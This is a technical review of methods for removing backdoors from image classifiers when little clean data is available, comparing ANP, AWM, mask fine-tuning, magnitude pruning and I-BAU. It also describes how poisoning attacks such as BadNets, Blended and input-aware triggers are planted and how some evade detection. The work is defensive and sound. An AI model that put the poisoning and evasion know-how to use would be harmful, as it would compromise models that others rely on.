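# Removing backdoors from neural networks with little or no clean data

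## What clean data do in backdoor removal

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or change the attacker chose beforehand. The network otherwise works normally. Removing a backdoor means eliminating that behaviour from a trained network while keeping its other abilities. Most removal methods require a clean set, a collection of examples that the defender trusts to contain no triggers. The size of that set is the clean-data budget, and how small it can be depends on what the method uses the examples for.

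### A worked case

Backdoor removal is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (32 × 32 pixels) in ten classes such as plane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with BadNets, the oldest method in the field. They took 5% of the training images from every class except "plane" and stamped a trigger, a 3 × 3 black-and-white checkerboard, in the bottom right corner of each. They changed the labels of these images to "plane", the target class, which is the label the attacker wants triggered images to receive. Then they trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, in the ordinary way.

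The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. On the full training set, this recipe alters 5% of the images in every class except plane and moves them into the plane class. That is 2,250 images, so the plane class grows from 5,000 to 7,250, every other class shrinks to 4,750, and the poisoning rate is 4.5%.

Two numbers describe the result. Write f for the model, x for a test image, y for its true class, T(x) for the same image with the trigger added and t for the target class. Then:

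- clean accuracy (ACC) = Pr[f(x) = y]
- attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[f(T(x)) = t, given y ≠ t]

Wu and Wang's backdoored network had an accuracy (ACC) of 93.73% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.97%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, reports an ACC of 93.65% for a close relative of the same network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, so accuracy alone would not reveal the backdoor.

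Wu and Wang include the condition "given y ≠ t" to exclude test images that already show planes, because a healthy network should classify those as planes with or without a checkerboard. Some definitions omit this condition, including the one in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Under those definitions, a perfectly repaired network would still have an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10, so ASRs from different papers aren't always comparable.

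Neither ASR nor clean accuracy means much alone. A network that answered "cat" to everything would have an ASR of zero if the attacker's target were any other class. Yet *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that ASR was reported for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%. A low ASR also doesn't guarantee that a triggered image gets its correct label back, so BackdoorBench adds a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their original class.

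### The attacks that defences have to face

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the BadNets attack in *BadNets*, using handwritten digits and traffic signs. One trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended attack. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 to push the attack success rate above 90%, and they assumed the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. Most evaluations poison a far larger share of the training data. Abad and colleagues found that the most common rates were 1% and 5%, and that the most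 common attacks were BadNets and Blended.

The table lists the attacks that recur in the literature on repair. The figures are for Wu and Wang's CIFAR-10 models before repair. Wu and Wang did not test WaNet.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker does in training | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small checkerboard in one corner | Relabels 5% of images from other classes | 93.73 | 99.97 |
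| Blended | Random noise mixed faintly into the whole image | Relabels 5% of images from other classes | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| Input-aware | A different pattern for each image, made by a second network | Controls training; relabels triggered images | 93.89 | 98.49 |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | Controls training; relabels triggered images | – | – |
| SIG | A wave-like signal laid over the image | Adds the trigger to 80% of the target class, labels unchanged | 93.64 | 94.26 |
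| Clean-label | Checkerboards in all four corners | Same as SIG, and makes those images harder to recognise so that the network leans on the trigger | 93.78 | 99.94 |

SIG also leaves labels unchanged, so it too is a clean-label attack in the wider sense. Many early defences searched for one small pattern that would push every clean image into the same class, and took such a pattern as the sign of a backdoor. Nguyen and Tran (2020) designed the input-aware attack to evade this search. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, they trained their network so that a trigger made for one image would fail on another, which leaves no single pattern to find. On CIFAR-10, 99.32% of images with their own trigger went to the target class, while the network still classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made for another image.

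### The defender's position

The defender holds a finished model that was trained to order by someone else or downloaded from a public repository. The defender can read and change the weights but doesn't know the trigger, the target class, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed operate after training.

Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoored model can pass the natural check, which is to run it on some held-out images and accept it if the accuracy is good enough. They built their threat model around this check. On handwritten digits, their networks with a single-target backdoor had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor.

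A few hundred clean images are too few to train a network from scratch. Retraining part of the network is feasible, but it can leave the backdoor in place. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers (which extract visual features) and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network built the same way from a US model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the trigger alone did little harm. In the network built from the backdoored model, the groups of neurons that had fired for the trigger on US signs still fired for it on Swedish ones.

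The defender wants to remove those neurons, but they stay inactive on clean images, which are the only images the defender has.

### Search, accuracy and judgement

The defender has to activate the backdoor without its trigger, and this is the first use of clean data. Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning slightly changes neurons' weights in the direction that raises the error on clean images, then removes the most sensitive neurons. Adversarial unlearning searches for a single input change that makes the network fail on many clean images, then trains the network to resist it. Both methods use the error on the clean set to guide their search.

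Plain fine-tuning, which just continues training on clean images, has no such search, and it can stall when the network already classifies those images correctly. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on 5% of the training data. One network classified 99% of those images correctly before fine-tuning, and its neurons behaved much the same afterward. A network trained with twice as much poisoned data started at 92%, and fine-tuning changed it a good deal more. Wu and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that the first network had too little error left to change its weights much, which fits these results.

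Clean data also preserve accuracy. Any repair strong enough to break the backdoor can also damage useful features, and minimising the loss on correctly labelled clean images moves the network back towards correct predictions.

Finally, the defender uses clean data to set thresholds and to judge the outcome. Fine-pruning, an older method, removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and stops when accuracy on a clean validation set visibly drops. The defender can measure ACC on a clean set but not ASR, because the set contains no triggers. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack such as BadNets and using them against the unknown one, which worked for them on Blended. This requires a backdoored model for the same kind of task, which a defender with 50 images can't train. BackdoorBench offers backdoored models for download, but only for its own four datasets.

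### What a shortage does

Too few images leave the search poorly constrained. An input change that makes the network misclassify 5,000 varied images is probably related to the backdoor, whereas many unrelated changes can do the same for ten images. Accuracy suffers through overfitting, because the network can fit a handful of images perfectly while losing features it needs for everything else. Judging the repair is harder because of sampling error. A measured accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points with 5,000 images, 1.1 with 500 and 3.6 with 50. With 50 images, a three-point drop in accuracy caused by the repair is hard to distinguish from chance, and if the defender also used those images for the repair, the measured accuracy will be too high.

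Wu and Wang's fine-tuning baselines show that failing to remove the backdoor and losing accuracy can each happen without the other. They fine-tuned on 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images at two learning rates (which set the size of each training step), with five runs per setting. The second attack below is a variant of the input-aware attack in which each class has its own target.

| Clean images | Blended, low learning rate: ACC / ASR (%) | Input-aware, high learning rate: ACC / ASR (%) |
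|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 88.39 / 0.86 | 85.62 / 2.15 |
| 500 | 92.12 / 47.17 | 83.77 / 1.83 |
| 50 | 91.21 / 100.00 | 60.45 / 3.78 |

With 50 images, the gentle repair of the Blended model kept its accuracy above 91% but left the backdoor intact. The aggressive repair of the input-aware model removed the backdoor but also reduced accuracy by a third.

Worse, the defender sees only the ACC figures. On the Blended model with 500 images, the low learning rate gave an ACC of 92.12% and the high one 88.98%. Anyone choosing by clean accuracy would take the low rate, and with it an ASR of 47% instead of 10%. (Those ASR averages hide large swings, of about 20 points either way between runs, which is its own warning about small clean sets.)

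Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) give further evidence, in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, that search and accuracy depend on different properties of the data. They replaced the clean set with synthetic images and varied the properties of those images. When they made the model's predictions on the images more stable under small input changes, ASR after adversarial unlearning fell from 27% to 2%, but ACC stayed poor, between 72% and 82%. When they instead favoured images on which small changes in the weights had little effect on the loss, ACC rose to between 94% and 97%, but ASR stayed at 37% or more.

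### Why the right data may be missing

In-distribution data, meaning examples from the same source as the training set, are the natural choice for a clean set, but they are often unavailable. Companies train models on proprietary datasets that they never release, and Chen and colleagues point to platforms such as TensorFlow Hub, where anyone can download a model but often not the data used to train it. Privacy can also prevent sharing, so a hospital may be able to release a classifier but not the scans it was trained on.

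Abad and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume access to clean training data for models shared through Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. They think it is fairer to assume access to new examples with the same characteristics as the training data, and in their own threat models every defender has a clean holdout set, as is standard in the field. This still assumes too much for someone who has downloaded a specialised model and cannot collect such examples.

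In practice a defender may be in any of these situations, from the most comfortable down:

- A labelled, in-distribution set of 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. BackdoorBench gives this much to its fine-tuning defences.
- The same kind of set at 1% (500 images) or 0.1% (50 images, about five per class).
- Real images with something wrong with them: no labels, a few triggered examples mixed in, or shifted data, which differ systematically from the training images, for instance in lighting or source.
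- No real images, only synthetic ones that the defender generates with the help of the suspect model.
- The weights and nothing else. Among the repairs of finished models that BackdoorBench lists, only one needs so little: pruning by channel Lipschitz constant, which looks for channels that can magnify an input change unusually strongly.

The same percentage of clean data can mean very different numbers of images per class. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 250 images per class. Five per cent of Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, is twice as many images in total but only 25 per class. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did markedly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on three smaller datasets, which could be because it is harder or because there were fewer clean images per class. Over 73% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or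 the even simpler digit dataset MNIST. When they reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, several greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, including I-BAU, the best-known form of adversarial unlearning. The amount of clean data that suffices on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how much a larger model needs.

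## How many clean images neuron pruning needs

Wu and Wang designed adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) for defenders with very little data. They reported in 2021 that with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, ANP removed six different backdoors and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. With 50 images, they found, it still removed nearly all of them. Three later groups re-ran ANP with 500 images. It removed most of the backdoors in two of these re-tests and had mixed results in the third, but in all three, accuracy fell two to four times as much as Wu and Wang had reported with 500 images.

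### How ANP finds backdoor neurons

A neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a bias b and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function σ. ANP scales the weights and the bias by small relative amounts, δ and ξ:

h = σ((1 + δ) w·x + (1 + ξ) b)

Every neuron gets its own δ and ξ, which must stay between −ε and ε. ANP chooses all of them together so that the network does as badly as possible on the clean images. In symbols, it looks for

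max over δ, ξ of L(1 + δ, 1 + ξ)

where L is the classification loss on the clean set when these factors multiply the weights and biases.

This search needs no trigger. A backdoor neuron barely activates on clean images, but increasing its weights and bias can activate it anyway, and the network then predicts the target class. Wu and Wang tested this on three ResNet-18 networks: one healthy, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At the same ε, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the healthy one, and most of their errors were predictions of the target class.

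BadNets enlarges the target class, so a perturbed network might default to that class because it is the largest. To rule out this explanation, Wu and Wang trained a healthy network on equally unbalanced data, using extra genuine photographs of planes. Its error rate under perturbation was close to that of the ordinary healthy network.

Having found a damaging perturbation, ANP looks for neurons whose removal would make it harmless. Each neuron gets a pruning mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and ANP minimises

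α L(m, 1) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L(m + δ, 1 + ξ)

The first term is the masked network's loss on clean images, and minimizing it protects accuracy. The second is the network's loss under the worst perturbation, which ANP can lower by shrinking the masks of the neurons through which the perturbation raises the loss. α sets the balance between the two terms. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

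ANP starts with every mask at 1 and works through the clean images in batches of up to 128. For each batch, it draws a random perturbation, moves it one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it to the allowed range. Then it adjusts the masks slightly to lower the objective. After 2,000 rounds, it sets every mask below 0.2 to 0 and every other mask to 1. The surviving weights keep their original values because ANP does no fine-tuning. On a Blended backdoor with 500 clean images, it removed 233 neurons in about four minutes.

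Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output to a standard range. If ANP enlarged a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor, the normalisation would cancel the change. In these networks, ANP instead perturbs and masks the normalisation's two trainable parameters, a scale and a shift.

Wu and Wang used a threshold to decide which neurons to prune, rather than pruning a fixed fraction, because the threshold transferred better between networks. Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 worked on the four architectures they tried, whereas the right fraction differed between them. The perturbation budget, ε, transferred less well. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, the masks did not converge at ε = 0.4, and they had to halve it.

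The perturbation is essential to the method. When Wu and Wang switched it off by setting α to 1, no mask came near zero. Pruning the neurons with the smallest masks still removed the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy. A stronger perturbation did not always work better. With ε = 0.4, the Blended backdoor's ASR was 0.46% after pruning with a one-step perturbation and 31.34% with a ten-step one, even though the ten-step version removed more neurons. Wu and Wang attribute this to a strong perturbation making so many neurons sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out.

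### Why a small set might be enough

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so it can fit a few hundred images in many ways that harm the network's performance on other images. ANP sets one mask per neuron and can only remove neurons. Wu and Wang say this is why ANP works with so little data.

The argument is plausible but largely inconclusive, because ANP still has nearly 100 masks per image with 50 images, so it can overfit too.

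Wu and Wang trained their networks on 90% of CIFAR-10's training images and drew the clean sets from the other 10%. The clean images were therefore new to the networks but came from the same source, so the experiments don't test how well ANP works with shifted data. The table gives their ANP results, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | No defence: ACC / ASR (%) | 5,000 images | 500 images | 50 images |
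|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73 / 99.97 | 93.01 / 3.34 | 90.20 / 0.45 | 86.62 / 0.45 |
| Blended | 94.82 / 100.00 | 93.86 / 2.13 | 93.44 / 0.46 | 88.12 / 5.70 |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.89 / 98.49 | 93.40 / 1.32 | 92.62 / 0.88 | 88.54 / 1.84 |
| Input-aware, a target for each class | 94.10 / 92.88 | 93.56 / 0.79 | 92.79 / 0.86 | 85.66 / 1.43 |
| Clean-label | 93.78 / 99.94 | 93.37 / 3.65 | 92.67 / 3.98 | 86.73 / 0.23 |
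| SIG | 93.64 / 94.26 | 93.65 / 0.28 | 93.40 / 0.28 | 89.54 / 2.85 |

On average over the six attacks, ACC falls by 0.5 points with 5,000 clean images, 1.5 with 500 and 6.5 with 50, so most of the loss occurs between 500 and 50 images. The average ASR stays between 1% and 2.1% in all three cases.

### The baselines at the same budgets

Wu and Wang compared ANP with three other repairs. Two were plain fine-tuning, at two learning rates, and fine-pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean images and then fine-tunes. The third, mode connectivity repair, trains a continuous path of networks between two backdoored ones and takes a network from partway along it. These are the averages over the same six attacks:

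| Method | 5,000 images: ACC / ASR (%) | 500 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 93.5 / 1.9 | 92.5 / 1.2 | 87.5 / 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning, low rate | 87.1 / 2.1 | 90.5 / 12.4 | 88.9 / 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning, high rate | 85.3 / 1.7 | 87.0 / 3.0 | 79.5 / 24.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 86.7 / 2.2 | 92.0 / 21.3 | 90.4 / 34.2 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 88.3 / 8.8 | 86.3 / 16.3 | 81.1 / 32.8 |

With 5,000 images, fine-tuning removes the backdoors about as well as ANP, but it lowers accuracy by seven to nine points. With 50 images, every baseline leaves an average ASR above 24%. The Blended backdoor accounts for much of these averages, since its ASR stays at 99.9% or more after fine-pruning and both kinds of fine-tuning.

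Other backdoors were easy to remove even with 50 images. Low-rate fine-tuning cut the success rate of the single-target input-aware attack to 1.24%, and fine-pruning cut those of the clean-label attack and SIG to 1.35% and 0.13%. ANP's advantage in these tables is that it worked on all six attacks, which matters to a defender who doesn't know which one to expect.

Oddly, fine-tuning and fine-pruning kept more accuracy with 500 images than with 5,000. Wu and Wang suggest that a network can fit 500 images easily and so keeps more of its original accuracy. If they are right, the network changes less with 500 images, which would also help explain why more of the backdoor survives.

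### Problems in the tables

Wu and Wang write that ANP "always" brings the attack success rate below 5%, even with 50 clean images, but their table gives 5.70 ± 8.87% for the Blended attack. Over five runs, that mean and spread are possible only if at least one run ended above 16%. A defender who has 50 images and runs ANP once could therefore be left with a working backdoor.

Some entries also repeat across image budgets when they should differ. ANP's ASR on BadNets is 0.45 ± 0.17 with both 500 and 50 images, and mode connectivity repair's ACC on SIG is 85.88 ± 0.56 at all three budgets.

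The ASRs for mode connectivity repair are even stranger. For each of the other five attacks, the two digits after the decimal point are the same at all three budgets (10.57, 13.57 and 43.57 for Blended). Separate experiments would almost never produce this pattern. Copying errors could explain it, but those figures are weak evidence, and the identical BadNets entries also leave some doubt about ANP's result with 50 images. The re-tests by other groups are therefore more important.

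### Re-tests of ANP

All three re-tests come from papers that propose a competing method, so the researchers had little incentive to tune ANP well. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) tests ANP with six amounts of clean data, from 5,000 images down to ten. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) tests it against 14 attacks, and *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) tests it against ten. The table compares their averages for CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images.

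| Test of ANP | Attacks | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Chai and Chen | 5 | 4.7 | 20.3 |
| Karim and colleagues | 14 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 3.0 | 14.3 |

Chai and Chen expect a healthy network to have an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10, so they treat that as the floor and count anything below 15% as a removal. By that standard, ANP removed two of their five backdoors with 500 images and narrowly missed the cutoff on a third. The other two still had ASRs above 30%.

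The average in Li and colleagues' test combines very different results across the ten attacks. On seven of them, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet, ANP left an average ASR of only 3.5%. It left about 20% on each of DFST and LIRA, and 77% on FC. Li and colleagues class FC and DFST as attacks on the network's internal features. More clean images might not help with these attacks, since ANP can't find a backdoor whose neurons don't react unusually to perturbation.

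Karim and colleagues also ran ANP on a network with no backdoor, and its accuracy fell from 95.21% to 92.28%. A defender who repairs every suspect model will therefore lose accuracy on the ones that have no backdoor.

They also tested ANP on ImageNet, where 1% of the training set is about 12,800 images, or 13 per class. ANP lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average and brought the ASR of every attack below 14%. The accuracy loss was similar to that on CIFAR-10, though the ImageNet sample had 25 times as many images in total and only a quarter as many per class.

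### Masking weights instead of neurons

Chai and Chen identified two weaknesses in ANP. With ten clean images, the perturbed network's predictions no longer favoured the target class and were spread almost evenly over all ten classes, so the search no longer found the backdoor. In small networks with batch normalisation, pruning a neuron removes a whole channel, which may also carry useful information.

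Their alternative, adversarial weight masking (AWM), makes two changes. First, it searches for a change to the input: a single pattern Δ that makes the network misclassify as many clean images as possible when added to all of them. This pattern stands in for the unknown trigger. Second, it puts a mask on every weight and lets the masks stay anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is no pruning threshold to choose. AWM minimises

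α L(m; x) + β max over Δ of L(m; x + Δ) + γ Σ m

The absolute changes in Δ can sum to at most τ, and the last term pushes masks towards zero. AWM alternates between several steps that improve Δ and several that adjust the masks, and restarts Δ from zero each time because the masked network has changed. Chai and Chen set τ to 1,000, although one of the real triggers measured only about 115. They found that values from 50 to 1,000 worked and recommend the lower end, because a larger Δ reduces accuracy more.

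The table shows their results averaged over five attacks on ResNet-18. The networks began with an ACC of 88.2%, and the floor for ASR is again about 10%.

| Clean images | ANP: ACC / ASR (%) | AWM: ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.9 / 17.3 | 86.9 / 11.4 |
| 500 | 83.5 / 20.3 | 85.2 / 10.6 |
| 200 | 83.1 / 27.4 | 84.5 / 12.1 |
| 100 | 79.4 / 23.7 | 83.4 / 11.1 |
| 50 | 72.6 / 12.8 | 78.9 / 12.0 |
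| 10 | 61.9 / 36.2 | 75.1 / 9.8 |

With one image per class, AWM reduced the success rates of all five backdoor attacks about as low as they could go. Accuracy fell by 13 points, which is more than the "minimal" loss Chai and Chen describe. AWM sometimes failed even with more images. With 50 images, one of the five attacks still succeeded 26% of the time. On a small VGG network (an older, simpler design with six convolutional layers), AWM failed to remove the same attack at every sample size from 500 images down to 50.

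ANP did far worse than AWM on that small network. Even with 5,000 clean images, ANP lost 18 points of accuracy on average, and with 50 it lost 38. Wu and Wang had found ANP reliable on VGG-19, a much larger network of the same family, so the number of clean images ANP needs depends heavily on the architecture.

AWM needs less data than ANP even though it has one mask per weight, which makes thousands of times as many masks. This weakens the argument that ANP needs little data because it has few masks. Chai and Chen's ablation, which added their changes to ANP one at a time, gives stronger evidence. With ten images, moving from neuron masks to soft weight masks cut the average ASR from 36% to 12% and raised ACC from 61% to 67%. Replacing the neuron perturbation with the search for a trigger then raised ACC to 76% and barely changed the ASR. The number of masks evidently matters less than what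 they can do. A soft mask can weaken one harmful connection and leave the rest of the neuron alone, while ANP has to keep or discard the whole neuron.

Small differences at ten images are not very reliable, however. Two of Chai and Chen's ablations appear to include the same version of AWM, without the term that pushes masks towards zero, yet its ACC on BadNets is 80% in one and 66% in the other. Their results for ANP with 100 clean images also vary, with an ASR against the same attack of 61.64% in one table and 31.64% in another.

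Masking only part of the network might reduce the number of clean images needed. With 100 clean images, Chai and Chen masked one layer of the small VGG network at a time. Masking only the first convolutional layer left an ASR of 3%, while masking only the sixth left 60%. Wu and Wang had earlier seen something similar in a small network for handwritten digits, where removing just two neurons from a convolutional layer removed the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. The triggers in both cases were simple visual patterns, which early layers may be enough to detect.

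### Mask fine-tuning without an adversarial search

Karim and colleagues' method, neural mask fine-tuning, drops the adversarial search and trains one mask per neuron on blends of clean images. The blending technique, MixUp, mixes the pixels and labels of two images in the same proportion, for example 70% cat and 30% truck. A handful of images can produce an unlimited number of blends.

They prove, for two-class problems and triggers below a certain size, that the loss on blended images is an upper limit on the loss the defender wants to minimise, which is the loss on triggered images with their correct labels. The proof also assumes that the network responds no more steeply to the trigger than to the image itself. This is true of a repaired network but hardly of a backdoored one, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

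The method protects accuracy in two ways. It gives each mask a lower limit that depends on the layer, so it weakens neurons but never deletes them. It also adds a mask regulariser, which penalises the distance between the masks and their starting value of 1, whereas AWM's penalty pushes masks towards zero. Karim and colleagues make their penalty inversely proportional to the number of images per class, so it is strongest when data are scarcest.

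On a WaNet backdoor, a network that began with an ACC of 92.3% kept 89.7% with 500 images, 88.0% with 100 and 82.5% with ten. The ASR was 2.4% with 500 images and rose only to 4.6% with 100 and 5.9% with ten. Results were nearly the same for LIRA, one of the attacks ANP handled poorly in Li and colleagues' test, with 81.9% ACC and 6.5% ASR at ten images. These ACC losses of about ten points are smaller than AWM's 13, but the attacks and networks differ.

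In the ablation, removing the regulariser lowered clean accuracy by around seven points. Removing the blending generally raised clean accuracy a little, but it also raised the attack success rate by about six points.

### Pruning by magnitude

Li and colleagues look for neurons whose weights are larger than their usefulness for the task would justify. Training usually includes weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero, so a neuron with large weights should matter for the task. Backdoor neurons are an exception because part of their weight is used only to respond to the trigger.

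Their method, magnitude-based neuron pruning, exaggerates this mismatch in three stages:

1. It trains a copy of the network to do badly on the clean images while shrinking its weights. The neurons that serve the normal task shrink fastest, which leaves those of the backdoor exposed.
2. On this damaged copy, it looks for masks between 0 and 1 that restore accuracy, with a penalty on keeping large neurons.
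3. On the original network, it looks for masks between 1 and 2 that enlarge neurons as far as accuracy allows, which marks the ones worth protecting.

It then adds the two masks for each neuron and removes the 30 neurons with the lowest totals from the original network.

With 500 images, the average ACC across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 was 92.23% and the average ASR was 4.03%. Li and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 2.19 points, but the undefended figures they list average 92.94%, not the 94.42% they print, so the loss was about 0.7 points. DFST remained a problem, with an ASR of 20%.

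They also varied the size of the clean set from 50 to 2,500 images for BadNets. They report that the size affected accuracy more than it affected backdoor removal. In their tests, 50 images were sometimes enough to bring ASR below 5%, and 500 images kept the accuracy loss under three points.

Repair with those 500 clean images works less well when the attacker poisons fewer training images. When 2,500 training images carried the BadNets trigger, the repair lowered accuracy by half a point and left an ASR of 0.4%. When only 250 did, accuracy fell by 6.6 points and the ASR was still 10.4%. Li and colleagues think that at low poisoning rates the backdoor's neurons are harder to distinguish from the clean ones. Most of the tests in this section used poisoning rates of 5% or 10%, so the numbers of clean images they report may be too low for an attacker who poisons less.

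### Whether accuracy or removal fails first

As the clean set shrinks, mask-based methods usually lose accuracy before they stop removing the backdoor. Low-rate fine-tuning does the reverse. With 50 images in Wu and Wang's tests, it kept an average ACC of 89% but left an average ASR of 44%.

This is likely because fine-tuning stalls once the network classifies all the clean images correctly, whereas ANP keeps shrinking masks because each new perturbation causes new errors, however few images it has. AWM's artificial trigger and MixUp's blended images have the same effect. With few images, some of the shrinking affects useful neurons, and an accuracy term computed on 50 images does little to prevent this.

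The search also fails when there are too few clean images. In Chai and Chen's tests of ANP on CIFAR-10, this happened at around ten images, when the perturbations stopped pointing to the target class and the average ASR rose back to 36%.

A low ASR just above that point can be misleading. One of Chai and Chen's backdoors, which uses a watermark as its trigger, survived ANP with 5,000, 500, 200 and 100 clean images, at ASRs between 34% and 66%. With 50 images the ASR dropped to 9%, but ACC had fallen to 71%. The ASR probably dropped because ANP had removed so much of the network that it removed the backdoor too.

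The order can also reverse with the task. Chai and Chen repeated their experiments on 43 classes of German traffic signs. With one image per class, ANP lost only about one point of accuracy on ResNet-18, but it left the watermark backdoor at 47% and two others at 14% and 18%. Traffic signs of one type look much alike, so one example per class may be enough to preserve accuracy. A defender who checked only accuracy on this task would not have noticed that the backdoors still partly worked.

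## How many clean images adversarial unlearning and fine-tuning need

Adversarial unlearning and fine-tuning change a network's weights, whereas ANP and AWM only weaken or remove existing neurons or weights. The strongest claim for a small clean set among unlearning and fine-tuning methods is that 100 images are enough, based on one attack against one small network. When another group tested the same method with 500 images, it failed against all twelve attacks on one network and seven of ten on another. Newer methods have done much better with 500 images, though not on every network.

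### How I-BAU works

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU). Given n clean images x with labels y, I-BAU looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Like AWM's Δ, δ is a single pattern added to every image as a stand-in for the unknown trigger, and C limits its size. The inner step finds the δ that raises the loss most across the clean set. The outer step changes the weights so that the network classifies the images correctly even with δ added. With I-BAU, the defender doesn't need to know the target class, because δ pushes images away from their correct labels rather than towards a particular wrong one.

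One way to solve this is to find δ, train the network against it, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried that 20 times on a BadNets backdoor, using an existing method for finding shared perturbations. The attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and varied a lot between runs. The implicit hypergradient adds to each weight update a term that estimates how the worst δ will shift as the weights change. In practice the search never finds the exact worst δ, and the added term makes the update more dependable despite that.

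The limit C on the trigger's norm is easy to choose. Zeng and colleagues set it to 10, which is above the norm of 8.7 for one of their real triggers, a watermark. Larger limits did little harm to accuracy in their test on traffic signs, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can set C high.

### What the theory says about 100 images

A repair that works on the clean set has to carry over to new images. Zeng and colleagues derive upper limits on how often a repaired model misclassifies a new image with δ added. For a linear classifier the limit is

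E + 2B(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/2n)

E is the share of clean images that, with δ added, the classifier gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. B is the largest norm the weights may have, and χ is the largest norm of any image. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − ξ if the clean images are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new images.

Both added terms shrink as 1/√n, but at n = 100 they are far too large to be useful. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.37, so a perfect score on the clean set would still allow an error rate of 37%. This term falls to 0.16 with 500 images and 0.05 with 5,000. The middle term depends on the image norm, which can be up to 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1. With that norm, C = 10 and weights of norm 1, the middle term is 13 at n = 100, although an error rate can't exceed 1. It would take about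 17,000 clean images to bring this term below 1.

The linear bound helps explain why backdoor removal needs less data than defending against ordinary adversarial examples, where the attacker can choose a different change for each image. The corresponding bound for adversarial examples has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 55.

For neural networks, the main added term is the product of a factor that shrinks roughly as ln(n)/√n and one that depends on the weights. Zeng and colleagues conclude that more clean images improve generalisation. Their formula as printed doesn't support this, because the second factor contains 1 + m√n·C, where m is the width of the first layer. This grows slightly faster than the first factor shrinks, so the product rises slowly with n. The cause seems to be a loose step in the proof, which gives every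 image its own copy of δ although the copies are identical. Using one copy would probably fix the problem. Even then, the bound would be uninformative at 100 images, because the part of the term that doesn't depend on the weights or the margin is already above 90.

Their measurements are more useful. On a ResNet-18 with a watermark backdoor, they measured the gap between the repaired network's error rates on the clean set and on unseen images, using the real trigger. It was 0.35 percentage points with 5,000 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 1.67 with 500. They don't report the gap for 100 images, but the same trend would put it at four or five points. They also found smaller gaps in wider networks and took this as agreement with the theorem, but the theorem's bound gets looser as a network gets wider.

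### I-BAU with fewer and fewer images

In their main experiments, Zeng and colleagues gave the defender 5,000 images from CIFAR-10's test set and a small VGG network trained with a 20% poisoning rate. Across seven backdoors with a single target class, I-BAU lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points and left an average attack success rate of 10.5%, about chance by their measure.

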